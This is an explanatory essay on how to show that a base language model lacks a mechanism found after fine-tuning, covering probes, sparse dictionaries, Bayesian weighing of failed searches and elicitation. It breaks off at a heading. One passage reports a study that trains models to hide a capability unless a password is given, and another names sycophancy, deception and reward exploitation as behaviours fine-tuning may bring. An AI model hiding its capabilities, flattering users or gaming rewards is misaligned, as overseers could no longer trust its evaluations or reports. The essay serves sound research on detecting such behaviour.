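# How to show that a base language model lacks a mechanism found after fine-tuning

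## What it means for a base model to lack a mechanism

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. The result is a *base model*, which continues any text it receives. *Post-training*, which is much shorter, turns the base model into a *tuned model* that acts as an assistant or solves problems. Researchers who look inside a tuned model sometimes find a *mechanism*, the internal cause of a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and ask where it came from. A *novelty claim* is the claim that post-training created the mechanism and that the base model has no counterpart to it.

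Claiming that a mechanism is new after fine-tuning implies that the base model lacks it. "Lacks" is ambiguous, so two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same base model and both be correct.

### From base model to tuned model

Post-training usually combines several methods. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts, token by token. For reasoning models, *distillation* means SFT on answers written by another, usually stronger, model. In *preference training*, the model learns from pairs of answers in which one is labeled as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.

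The source of the training text matters when judging whether a mechanism is new. SFT and distillation can train a model on text it would never have written, whereas RL trains it on its own output. Many researchers conclude from this that RL can only bring out what was already there, because a model that never writes a correct solution receives no reward to learn from. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument but rejects its conclusion.

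The Allen Institute for AI has published a complete pipeline of this sort, with its data and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected maths, code and question-answering data, and training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the model to long documents. The institute then trained the base model into a "Think" version through SFT, DPO and RL, and an "RL-Zero" version through RL alone. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. This difference is one reason to expect post-training to rearrange existing mechanisms more than it adds new ones, although *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence for that view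 as inconclusive.

The training stages also overlap more than their names suggest. Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked "thinking" traces to prepare the model for post-training. A reasoning mechanism in the Olmo 3 base model might therefore come from the kind of text that post-training uses. Researchers can check this for Olmo 3 because its midtraining data are public, but most developers who release model weights don't release their midtraining data.

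### What researchers look for inside a model

The models discussed here are transformers, which keep a vector for each token position. Every layer adds to this vector, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens it to an addressable memory, because components write to parts of it that later components read. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier positions to the current one, whereas *MLP layers* use only the information already at the current position. To simplify, given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", an MLP layer might add "located in Paris" to the vector at "Tower", and an attention head might then carry this to "in", where the network forms its prediction. Heads can also work in sequence. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how a head in the second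 layer can read what a head in the first layer wrote. A *circuit*, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses the term, is the path through heads and MLP layers that computes some behaviour.

Many concepts correspond to *linear directions* in these vectors. In the classic example, the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this example back to 2013. To test for a direction, researchers train a *probe*, a linear classifier, to predict some property of the text from the activations (the numbers inside the network). Some concepts have another shape, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

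With a *sparse dictionary*, researchers don't have to choose the concept in advance. A program learns a long list of directions such that a few of them, added together, approximately reconstruct the activation at any token. Each entry is a *latent*, and researchers name it by looking at the texts on which it is active. One latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activation, the model wrote more about the bridge. A direction that researchers add to the activations in this way to change behaviour is a *steering vector*. A *crosscoder* is a dictionary for comparing two models, and it gives every latent one direction in the base model and one in the tuned model. A latent whose base direction has shrunk to zero looks like a concept that post-training added, but Minder and colleagues show that this is not always the case.

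Probes and dictionaries only observe, so researchers interfere with a component to learn whether it matters. *Ablation* removes the component's contribution. For example, researchers replace the output of one head with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and see whether "Paris" becomes less likely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists these and two other variants, which substitute random values or values from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines *activation patching* as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from an earlier run. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), one run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and another "The Colosseum is in". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with a single activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the prediction moves from "Rome"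 towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The saved activation can also come from a different model, as long as the two models are closely related, as a base model and its tuned version are.

### Four senses of "lacks"

A mechanism consists of representations, computation that uses them, and conditions that set it off. Any of these can be missing on its own.

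Some tuned models work on a problem for a few lines, write "Wait", and try another approach. Suppose that a base model, given the same problem, carries on to a wrong answer. There are several possible reasons:

| What the base model lacks | Inside the model | What an experimenter would see |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Nothing separates working that calls for a retry from working that does not | Probes and dictionaries find no such signal |
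| Use | The signal exists, but no later component turns it into a retry | Probes find the signal; strengthening it produces no retry |
| Trigger | The signal and the components that act on it both exist, but the usual prompts leave them idle | The usual prompts produce no retry; an unusual prompt or a steering vector does |
| Behaviour | Any of the above, apart from an idle circuit that some input can set off | No retry under any input |

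Most studies start from a behaviour that the base model lacks, but this alone is little evidence that it lacks the mechanism. A model that has the behaviour may also lack the mechanism. For example, a base model might write "wait" and start again because it is continuing a transcript in which people do so, using components quite unlike those of the tuned model. The tuned model's mechanism could then still be new.

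At least one base model seems to have the representation behind "wait" without using it. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction from the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. This direction caused retries in a distilled descendant of that model but not in the base model itself. Fine-tuning therefore did not create the concept this direction represents, though it may well have created the link from the concept to the retry.

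A base model may have a mechanism and lack only the trigger for it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for reasoning models trained by RL, separating the mechanism that carries out a reasoning step from the rule that decides when to take it. If the base model lacks only the rule, then supplying the timing from outside should close much of the performance gap with the tuned model. In the paper's measurements, it does for RL-trained models but mostly does not for distilled ones. However, the steering vectors in that experiment were trained on the tuned model's output, so they may have supplied the behaviour rather than triggered one the base model already had.

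### Present but not used

The distinction between representation and use has a longer history. In 2023 Harding proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the system uses that information for its task (a third criterion concerns misrepresentation). *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives a simple test of use. If a model represents "People" as plural, editing this representation to singular should make "is" a more probable next word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about what a system represents less general. This objection has some force when the claim is that fine-tuning created a mechanism, because a base model that continues text and a tuned model that answers questions are arguably doing different tasks. The base model may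 then appear not to use a representation only because nobody gave it a task that calls for it.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, directly measured the gap between what models represent and how they answer, using true and false negated statements such as "Lyon is not in Spain". The experiment covered six base models and their tuned versions. A linear probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six base models, but some of those models answered poorly. Laubrock scored the answers by d′, a measure of discrimination on which 0 is chance, negative values mean the model gets true and false backwards, and 4.54 was the maximum for this set. The base version of OLMo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3) scored 0.80, and that of Apertus 1.5, another open model, scored −0.88. After SFT they scored 3.36 and 4.54 respectively. The base models of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 already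 had perfect scores, so even this well-measured deficit is found only in some base models.

Laubrock then took the SFT version's activations at the tokens of the statement, at layer 12 of 32, and patched them into the OLMo 2 base model. This transferred 82% of the improvement (the same swap in Apertus transferred at most 23%), although every later layer was still the base model's own. Those later layers could evidently use the truth value of a negated statement when they received it in a suitable form. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present in a form the probe can use, but the rest of the network may not be able to use that form. Whether OLMo 2's deficit is one of representation or of use depends partly on how those terms are defined, and anyone making a novelty claim about it would have to state which they mean.

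Lee and colleagues offer a definition strict enough to fail. Fix a model, a location l in it, a feature y and a set of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and offset b keep the average error of the prediction within a tolerance ε:

average over inputs x of error( W · activation_l(x) + b , y(x) ) ≤ ε

Denying this means claiming that *every* choice of W and b gives an error above ε. That is a strong claim, and it still doesn't rule out non-linear representations. It also depends heavily on the choice of y. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the colours would have concluded that the model had at best a poor linear representation of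 the board.

### Absence comes in degrees

In practice, the parts of a mechanism vary in strength and are not just present or absent. Laubrock cites work by Heidari and colleagues finding that the base model already represents that it is undergoing an evaluation, and that SFT amplifies this representation. SFT did not create the representation, but an effect that depends on its strength might appear only in the tuned model.

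Absence can also be defined by behaviour. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays above a threshold τ, even after small changes of wording. Below the threshold, it distinguishes "latent" capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from "absent" ones, which need training. The distinction is sensible, but whether a capability counts as absent then depends on how hard somebody has tried *elicitation*, which means getting the model to show what it can already do.

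Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model's chance of solving it per attempt is below about 0.023, roughly the highest rate compatible with 128 failures in a row. They treat it as reliably solvable if the chance is at least 0.125, or one expected success in eight attempts. If a problem has five steps that succeed independently, a base model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem at a rate of 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If RL raises each step to 70%, the rate becomes 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, which moves the problem from "beyond the model" to "reliably solvable".

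At a success rate of 0.0024 per attempt, the base model has about a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts and about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Whether it "lacks" the capability therefore depends on the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but the same figures could also be described as RL strengthening five old skills.

The choice of inputs can matter as much as the threshold. In a second task, Laubrock asked base and tuned models whether a human or an AI had written a text. Post-training changed d′ by an average of 0.43 in absolute value. Moving the question from after the text to before it changed the measured effect of post-training by an average of 0.30. d′ declined after post-training under all three of Laubrock's prompts in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type.

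A claim that a mechanism is new therefore has to specify the sense in which the base model lacks it, the threshold for absence, and the inputs tested. "The base model cannot backtrack" specifies none of these. Another laboratory could disprove a more specific claim, such as: "On these 500 maths problems, with a plain prompt and no worked examples, the base model retries in fewer than one answer in a thousand, and adding this direction at any strength that leaves the text coherent does not raise the rate."

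### Why it matters whether the mechanism is new

Whether a base model lacks a mechanism affects how much we can learn about its fine-tuned descendants by studying it. Minder and colleagues point out that many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers come in with fine-tuning. They name sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as an existing example, and deception and the exploitation of reward signals as possible results of RL on long-horizon tasks, which take many steps to complete. If post-training mostly reuses existing parts, an inventory of the base model would list most of the ingredients in advance, and a check of each new descendant could concentrate on what had changed. But the inventory would miss any new parts that post-training builds, including any that produce these worrying behaviours.

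How much researchers can learn from a base model depends on the sense in which it lacks the mechanism. If only the trigger is missing, they could in principle find and study the entire circuit before any post-training. If the model has the concept but does not yet use it in the relevant way, they could find the concept but could not tell from the base model alone what a tuned model would do with it. A developer who wrongly believes that post-training created a mechanism will look for its origin in the post-training data and may try to remove it there, while the same parts remain available in every other model built on that base. A developer who wrongly believes that the base model already had the mechanism will be falsely reassured about the tuned model when an inspection of the base model finds nothing.

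## Why absence is harder to support than presence

Failing to find a mechanism in a base model is evidence that the model lacks it only if the search would probably have found it had it been there. Presence is easier to support because one confirmed example is enough, no matter how many other searches have failed.

The philosopher Karl Popper described this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He called "there is a white raven" a strictly existential statement. One white raven verifies it and refutes its negation, "there are no white ravens". No finite number of black ravens can verify the negation, because a white one may be somewhere nobody has looked. A novelty claim includes a negation of this kind about the base model, namely that no prompt, direction or circuit in it yields the mechanism.

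Nobody can check every combination of components and every prompt that might reveal a mechanism. Researchers could ablate Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads one at a time, but a circuit may need two or three heads, and there are about 524,000 pairs and 178 million triples. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are also more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of only 20 tokens.

A claim of absence is much easier to support when it covers only a short list of cases. To confirm that there is no white raven in a room, someone only has to look around it. Likewise, researchers could settle, with about half a million runs, the claim that ablating any single head changes the probability of "Wait" by less than one percentage point on a particular set of 500 prompts. The result would be as firm as any claim of presence, though it would leave open whether two heads produce the effect together,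 with each compensating when the other is ablated.

### What a failed search is worth

Most interesting claims of absence are too broad to check exhaustively, so researchers must judge how much a failed search should change their minds. Medical researchers have often judged this badly. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins, the drug octreotide and an injection called sclerotherapy. According to a reported calculation, the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it had only 100. This gave it a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if the treatments differed by the amount that mattered to doctors. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

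"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", the popular slogan that Altman and Bland used as a title, is false as a general rule. A cabin owner who looks for bear tracks in the snow and sees none has some evidence that no bear came by. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that a failed search counts against a thing's existence whenever the search was more likely to turn up evidence if the thing existed than if it didn't. This condition isn't met if the owner has a friend staying who always covers up bear tracks, so the clean snow would then be no evidence either way. Similarly, a test that scores only answers in a chat format can't show that a base model lacks an ability if the model never writes in that format, because the model would fail whether or not it had the ability.

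Stephens's argument gives the direction of the change but not its size, which depends on two properties of the test. *Detection power*, d, is the probability that the test finds the mechanism if it is present. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the test reports a find if the mechanism is absent. If a is the probability of absence before the test, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(absent | not found) = a(1 − f) / [ a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d) ]

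Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.3 that the mechanism is absent, and uses a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a power of 0.6. The probability that the mechanism is absent and the test finds nothing is 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.285. The probability that it is present and the test misses it is 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. If the test finds nothing, the probability of absence is 0.285 / 0.565, or about 0.50, so the mechanism is about as likely to be present as absent. With a power of 0.95, the probability that the mechanism is present and the test misses it drops to 0.035, and finding nothing raises the probability of absence to about 0.89.

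A positive result is far more informative than a negative one, even with the weaker test. It raises the probability that the mechanism is present from 0.7 to 0.42 / 0.435, or about 0.97. The test would need a power of about 0.98 for a single negative result to raise the probability of absence to 0.95.

The starting value of 0.3 is a judgment, and a researcher who started at 0.7 would end at about 0.85 after the same miss with the weaker test. The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) avoids relying on a starting value by using a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. In one of its examples, finding a fossil of an intermediate form between two species supports the view that they share an ancestor. But if few animals fossilise, failing to find one is almost as probable with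 a shared ancestor as without, so it is weak evidence against a shared ancestor.

For the test with a power of 0.6, a positive result is 12 times as probable if the mechanism is present (0.6 / 0.05), whereas a null result is only 2.4 times as probable if it is absent (0.95 / 0.4). For the test with a power of 0.95, both ratios are 19. Popper's asymmetry is logical and holds for any test, but the asymmetry in the strength of evidence disappears when a test misses as rarely as it gives false alarms. The octreotide trial had a power of 5%, and the conventional threshold for significance also allows 5% false alarms, so the ratio for its null result was 1 and the result should not have changed anyone's mind about the treatments.

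Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this probabilistic view doesn't fit the sciences of the distant past, where researchers treat missing evidence as meaningful even though they hardly expected to find any. Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That is a good reason to follow up a failed search in a language model, for example by asking whether the method was too coarse, but I don't think it is a reason to believe the mechanism is absent.

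### Several tests with one blind spot

Running more tests can compensate for low power. Suppose four tests, each with a power of 0.6, all find nothing. If their errors are independent, the probability that all four miss a mechanism that is present is 0.4⁴, or about 0.026, and the probability of absence rises from 0.3 to about 0.93.

But suppose that whatever one test misses, the others miss too. The probability that all four miss a mechanism that is present is then 0.4. If their false alarms also coincide, the other three tests add no evidence, and the probability of absence is still about 0.50, as it was after one test.

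Different methods can easily miss the same mechanism. Linear probes, sparse dictionaries and steering vectors all represent a concept as a linear direction, so all three may do badly on a concept that the model represents differently. If researchers also apply all three at the same layer and to the last token of the same prompts, none of them will detect something that happens only at earlier tokens.

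Even a small gap in what the available methods can detect limits how strongly failed searches support absence. If the prior probability of absence is 0.3, and 10% of the forms the mechanism might take are undetectable by any available method, then failed searches can raise the probability of absence to at most 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 0.81. Raising it further requires a method with different assumptions.

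Counting non-significant results can also hide a real effect. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, of which only five found a significant reduction in deaths. The combined data showed a clear 22% reduction in deaths, but the non-significant results had long delayed recognition of the main drug, streptokinase. Researchers who have run a dozen weak steering experiments on a base model should likewise pool the measured effects before concluding anything from the number of failures.

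### Estimating detection power

All of these calculations need a value for d. Ecologists have a method for estimating it, because they routinely have to decide whether an animal that nobody saw was really absent. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, use repeated visits. If observers hear a toad at a pond on some visits and not on others, the silent visits to that pond are known misses, and their frequency shows how often a visit fails. In the simplest version, let ψ be the probability that toads live at a site and p the probability of detecting them on one visit if they do. The probability of hearing nothing in T visits is then:

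ψ(1 − p)ᵀ + (1 − ψ)

The left-hand term covers sites where the toads were present but missed, and the right-hand term covers sites without toads. Fitting ψ and p to the records from all sites together shows how many of the sites with no recorded toads probably had them.

MacKenzie and colleagues applied this to 29 wetlands in Maryland where volunteers had listened for frog and toad calls for three minutes per visit. Over an average of about nine visits per site, the volunteers heard American toads at 10 sites, or 34%. The researchers estimated that toads lived at 49% of the sites, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The volunteers heard spring peepers, a small frog, at 83% of the sites, close to the estimated 85%. Much the same effort therefore seriously undercounted the toad sites but found nearly all the peeper sites, which is a reason not to assume that a method good at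 detecting one mechanism will be as good at detecting another.

An analogous study of a language model could start from 200 concepts found in the tuned model. Researchers would train five sparse dictionaries on the base model, each from a different random starting point, and record which concepts appear in which dictionaries. Suppose the pattern implies that a concept present in the base model has a 30% chance of appearing in any one dictionary. The chance that it appears in none of the five would then be 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so some of the concepts missing from all five would probably still be in the base model.

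MacKenzie and colleagues warn against trusting the method's estimate when the detection probability p is below about 0.15 and there are fewer than seven visits, because the data then hardly help to distinguish a missed species from an absent one. They also leave open how to handle a p that varies between sites for unknown reasons. A concept that no dictionary of a given kind can represent would be missed in five searches out of five, just as an absent concept would. Repeated searches can therefore show how often a search misses a concept by chance, but not whether all the searches share a limitation. The method also assumes that nobody records a species that isn't there. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller et al., 2011) accounts for false detections too. In a language model, these would include latents that resemble the concept but stand for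 something else.

Researchers can check whether a method misses things by trying it on something they know is present. Chemists do this with a *positive control*, a sample known to contain the substance, and if the test comes out negative, they stop trusting its negative results elsewhere. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar control to language models. It trains them to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password, then tries to bring out the capability without the password. According to a forum post on the paper, fine-tuning worked best, showing the model a few examples or writing the start of its answer worked moderately well, and steering was not effective. On this evidence, failing to steer a base model into some behaviour is weak evidence that the mechanism is absent.

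It would be a mistake to apply values of d from these models directly to base models, though. In these models, training locked the hidden capability, whereas an unused mechanism in a base model may be weaker or may lack a connection. Researchers could build a closer control by planting the mechanism at several strengths, or by using a model whose pretraining data they control.

Even a very sensitive test can't show that an effect is exactly zero. Medical statisticians deal with this by using *equivalence tests*, in which researchers decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticise a trial that declared adenoid removal ineffective at preventing further ear infections, although its confidence interval included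 an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

For a base model, the margin might be a two-percentage-point increase in the retry rate. Researchers would steer the model along a direction and claim that the direction has no effect only if the whole confidence interval for the change lay within two points of zero. Narrow margins require many samples. For example, showing that a model retries in fewer than one answer in a thousand takes about 3,000 answers with no retries.

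### When elicitation installs the behaviour

Claims of presence can also be false, because the elicitation method may itself introduce the behaviour. This error is called *installation*. Suppose someone shows a base model ten examples of a word code invented after the model's pretraining. If the model correctly encodes an eleventh word, it learned the code from the prompt. Similarly, if a base model corrects its own errors after seeing ten solutions in which the writer spots an error and starts again, it may have learned to do so from the prompt.

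An optimised steering vector has even more room to carry new content. In Llama-3.1-8B, such a vector has 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at the usual precision, which is enough to store a few pages of text. The network may not be able to use all of that capacity, but a vector trained on thousands of a tuned model's answers can contain some information about them. Light fine-tuning can also add new content, because it changes the model's weights.

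Installation raises the false-alarm rate in the Bayesian calculation. Suppose an aggressive method produces the behaviour in 95% of models that have the mechanism and in half of those that lack it. With the same starting probabilities as before, a positive result raises the probability of presence from 0.7 to about 0.82, compared with 0.97 for the weaker test with fewer false alarms. A negative result raises the probability of absence from 0.3 to about 0.81, compared with 0.50 for the weaker test. Gentle methods are therefore better for showing presence and aggressive ones for showing absence. A researcher who wants to claim novelty should try hard to make the base model produce the behaviour, even with methods that would prove little if they succeeded.

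Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between elicitation and installation. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define elicitation as making a model more often produce behaviours it can already produce in practice with a given budget for sampling and search. Creation makes other behaviours possible within that budget. They reject the simpler distinction between zero and non-zero probability because a language model gives some probability to a vast number of token sequences.

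Reweighting the base model's existing answers can make a very rare answer common. Many forms of RL include a penalty for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of such training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β at 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a correct answer that was 22,000 times rarer than a wrong one could become equally common. Someone who had sampled the base model a thousand times would probably never have seen the correct answer and might think training had created it.

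Another approach is to measure how much information the training adds. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before training. They propose to compare the model's loss on each training example, measured just before it trains on that example, with its final loss on test data:

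excess description length = sum over examples of ( loss before training on the example − final test loss )

In a made-up case, a model that guesses at yes-or-no labels has a loss of 1 bit per label. If ten examples are enough to bring the loss down to 0.1 bits, the total is about 9 bits. If the loss stays at 1 bit for 800 examples before falling to 0.1, the total is about 720 bits. *Bits That Count* applies this measure across several model families and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, sometimes only a few bits from one example. Its controlled experiments causally link the difference to what the model had already learned. A small total is still not conclusive, because Donoway and colleagues show in toy models that one example can sometimes remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data.

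A cruder safeguard is to limit the number of parameters trained during elicitation. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used RL to train only 13 numbers (26 bytes) that adjust those weights along fixed directions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving word problems, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the model already.

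That model was not a base model, since it had already gone through instruction tuning. The size of the gain is also uncertain. In a second set-up reported by Morris and colleagues, the untrained model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K, so some of the 15 points may come from the format of the test. The gain is harder to dismiss on the more difficult problems in MATH500, where training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 64.6% to 74.6%. Failure with so few trained numbers is much weaker evidence than success. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83% on GSM8K, so anyone who had tried only SFT would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

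Researchers can also run their method on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) does this for sparse dictionaries, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It finds that automated scores of how well latents can be explained are similar for trained and random networks. One plausible reason is that a random network still carries information about its input, so a latent can respond specifically to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing. A latent with a convincing label is therefore poor evidence that pretraining gave the base model a concept, unless the same search finds no such latent in a random network.

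For steering, the simplest control is to add random vectors of the same length. If these also make the model retry, the retries come from the disturbance rather than the chosen direction. But random vectors aren't optimised, so they can't rule out that an optimised vector installed the behaviour. A better control is to train a vector by the same procedure to produce something the base model can't already know, such as a word code invented this morning. If that works, the procedure can install new behaviours, and its success with retries is only weak evidence that the base model already had the mechanism.

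Held-out tasks help show what a vector or a few examples supplied. Researchers might fit a vector on algebra problems, then test it on logic puzzles to see whether the model retries after mistakes or just writes "Wait" more often. A vector that only stored answers or stock phrases should fail this test. A vector that added a general rule for retrying could still pass, so success on new tasks is stronger evidence that the base model already had the mechanism when the vector had little room to store such a rule.

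## Concepts missing from a dictionary that is too small

Researchers often check whether a base model has a concept found in its tuned version by searching a sparse dictionary of the base model for a matching latent. If they find none, the base model may lack the concept, or the dictionary may just lack a latent for it. Even dictionaries with millions of latents often miss concepts that the model has.

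*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports a clear case from Anthropic. The researchers trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a tuned model. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. London has 32 boroughs, so about 13 seemed to be missing.

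If we treat the boroughs as a positive control, this search had about a 60% chance of finding a concept that is present, so not finding one is only weak evidence that it is absent.

Some of the misses may be due to the search and not the dictionary. For each concept, the researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. This procedure would miss a borough's latent that ranked sixth or was active only on an earlier token.

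### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Whether a concept has a latent depends heavily on how often it occurs in text. Templeton and colleagues counted how often 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not.

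The cut-off was similar across the categories and moved with the size of the dictionary. What counted was the number of live latents, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by that number:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents | Rough cut-off frequency |
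|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once per million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | once per 12 million tokens |

A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably have a latent in the largest dictionary but not in the other two. For a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens, a dictionary would need about 100 million live latents. If 65% of its latents were dead, as in the largest dictionary, it would need nearly 300 million in total. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They estimated that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model.

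Some latents classified as dead may also be ones that rarely activate. A latent for something that occurs once in 12 million tokens has roughly a 43% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million. Researchers who discard dead latents before searching may therefore remove the one they are looking for.

### Concepts without a latent of their own

Even a large enough dictionary can lack a single latent for a concept. One reason is *splitting*. The smallest Claude dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Someone who found the broad latent in a small dictionary of the tuned model, then looked for it in a large dictionary of the base model, might find only the narrower latents and report that the concept was missing.

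*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting by using latents to predict whether a word begins with a given letter. For "L", two latents gave much better predictions than the best single latent, so the dictionary had split the concept. For "N", adding a second latent made little difference.

In *absorption*, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with one latent for "starts with the letter L" and another for the token "lion". Training favours using few latents at a time, so the "lion" latent comes to include the first-letter information, and the general latent does not activate on "lion". The "lion" latent's label does not show that it also carries spelling information. *A is for Absorption* finds higher rates of absorption in wider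 and sparser dictionaries, so adding latents to catch rare concepts can make general ones harder to find.

Several latents can also jointly specify a concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The missing boroughs may be encoded this way. If so, the smaller dictionary would already contain the information, even though a larger one might give each borough its own latent.

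A search for individual latents can also miss concepts that occupy a plane or a curve instead of a single direction, like the circle for the days of the week. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this with artificial activations built from 100 features they chose, so they knew what a dictionary should contain. Eighty features pointed in generic directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Their dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 matched the true features poorly and had only about a 25% chance of reappearing when the researchers retrained the dictionary from a different random start. The dictionaries partly recovered the plane, so comparing whole subspaces would have revealed evidence of shared structure that comparing individual latents missed.

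Recovery can be poor in trained networks too. Templeton and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi, whose dictionaries had latents for only 9 of 180 board-state features in a transformer trained on Othello games. Linear probes can recover the board state from such a network, so nearly all of the missing features were probably present in it.

### What all the latents together leave out

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the latents left up to 35% unexplained. A search through the latents can't find a concept that exists only in the unexplained part.

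*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the reconstruction error of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map from the activation predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. In the middle layers, the part it could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of latents active at once stayed the same. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continued, some error would remain however many latents researchers added.

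This persistent part probably contains few ordinary concepts that merely lack a latent. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on it, they got worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents than from the linearly predictable part. But the model does use it, since leaving it out made next-token predictions worse, in proportion to the size of what was left out. A mechanism could therefore depend on something that no latent describes. Activation patching could still detect such a mechanism, because it copies the whole activation, including the part that the dictionary leaves out.

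### Why a missing latent is partly chance

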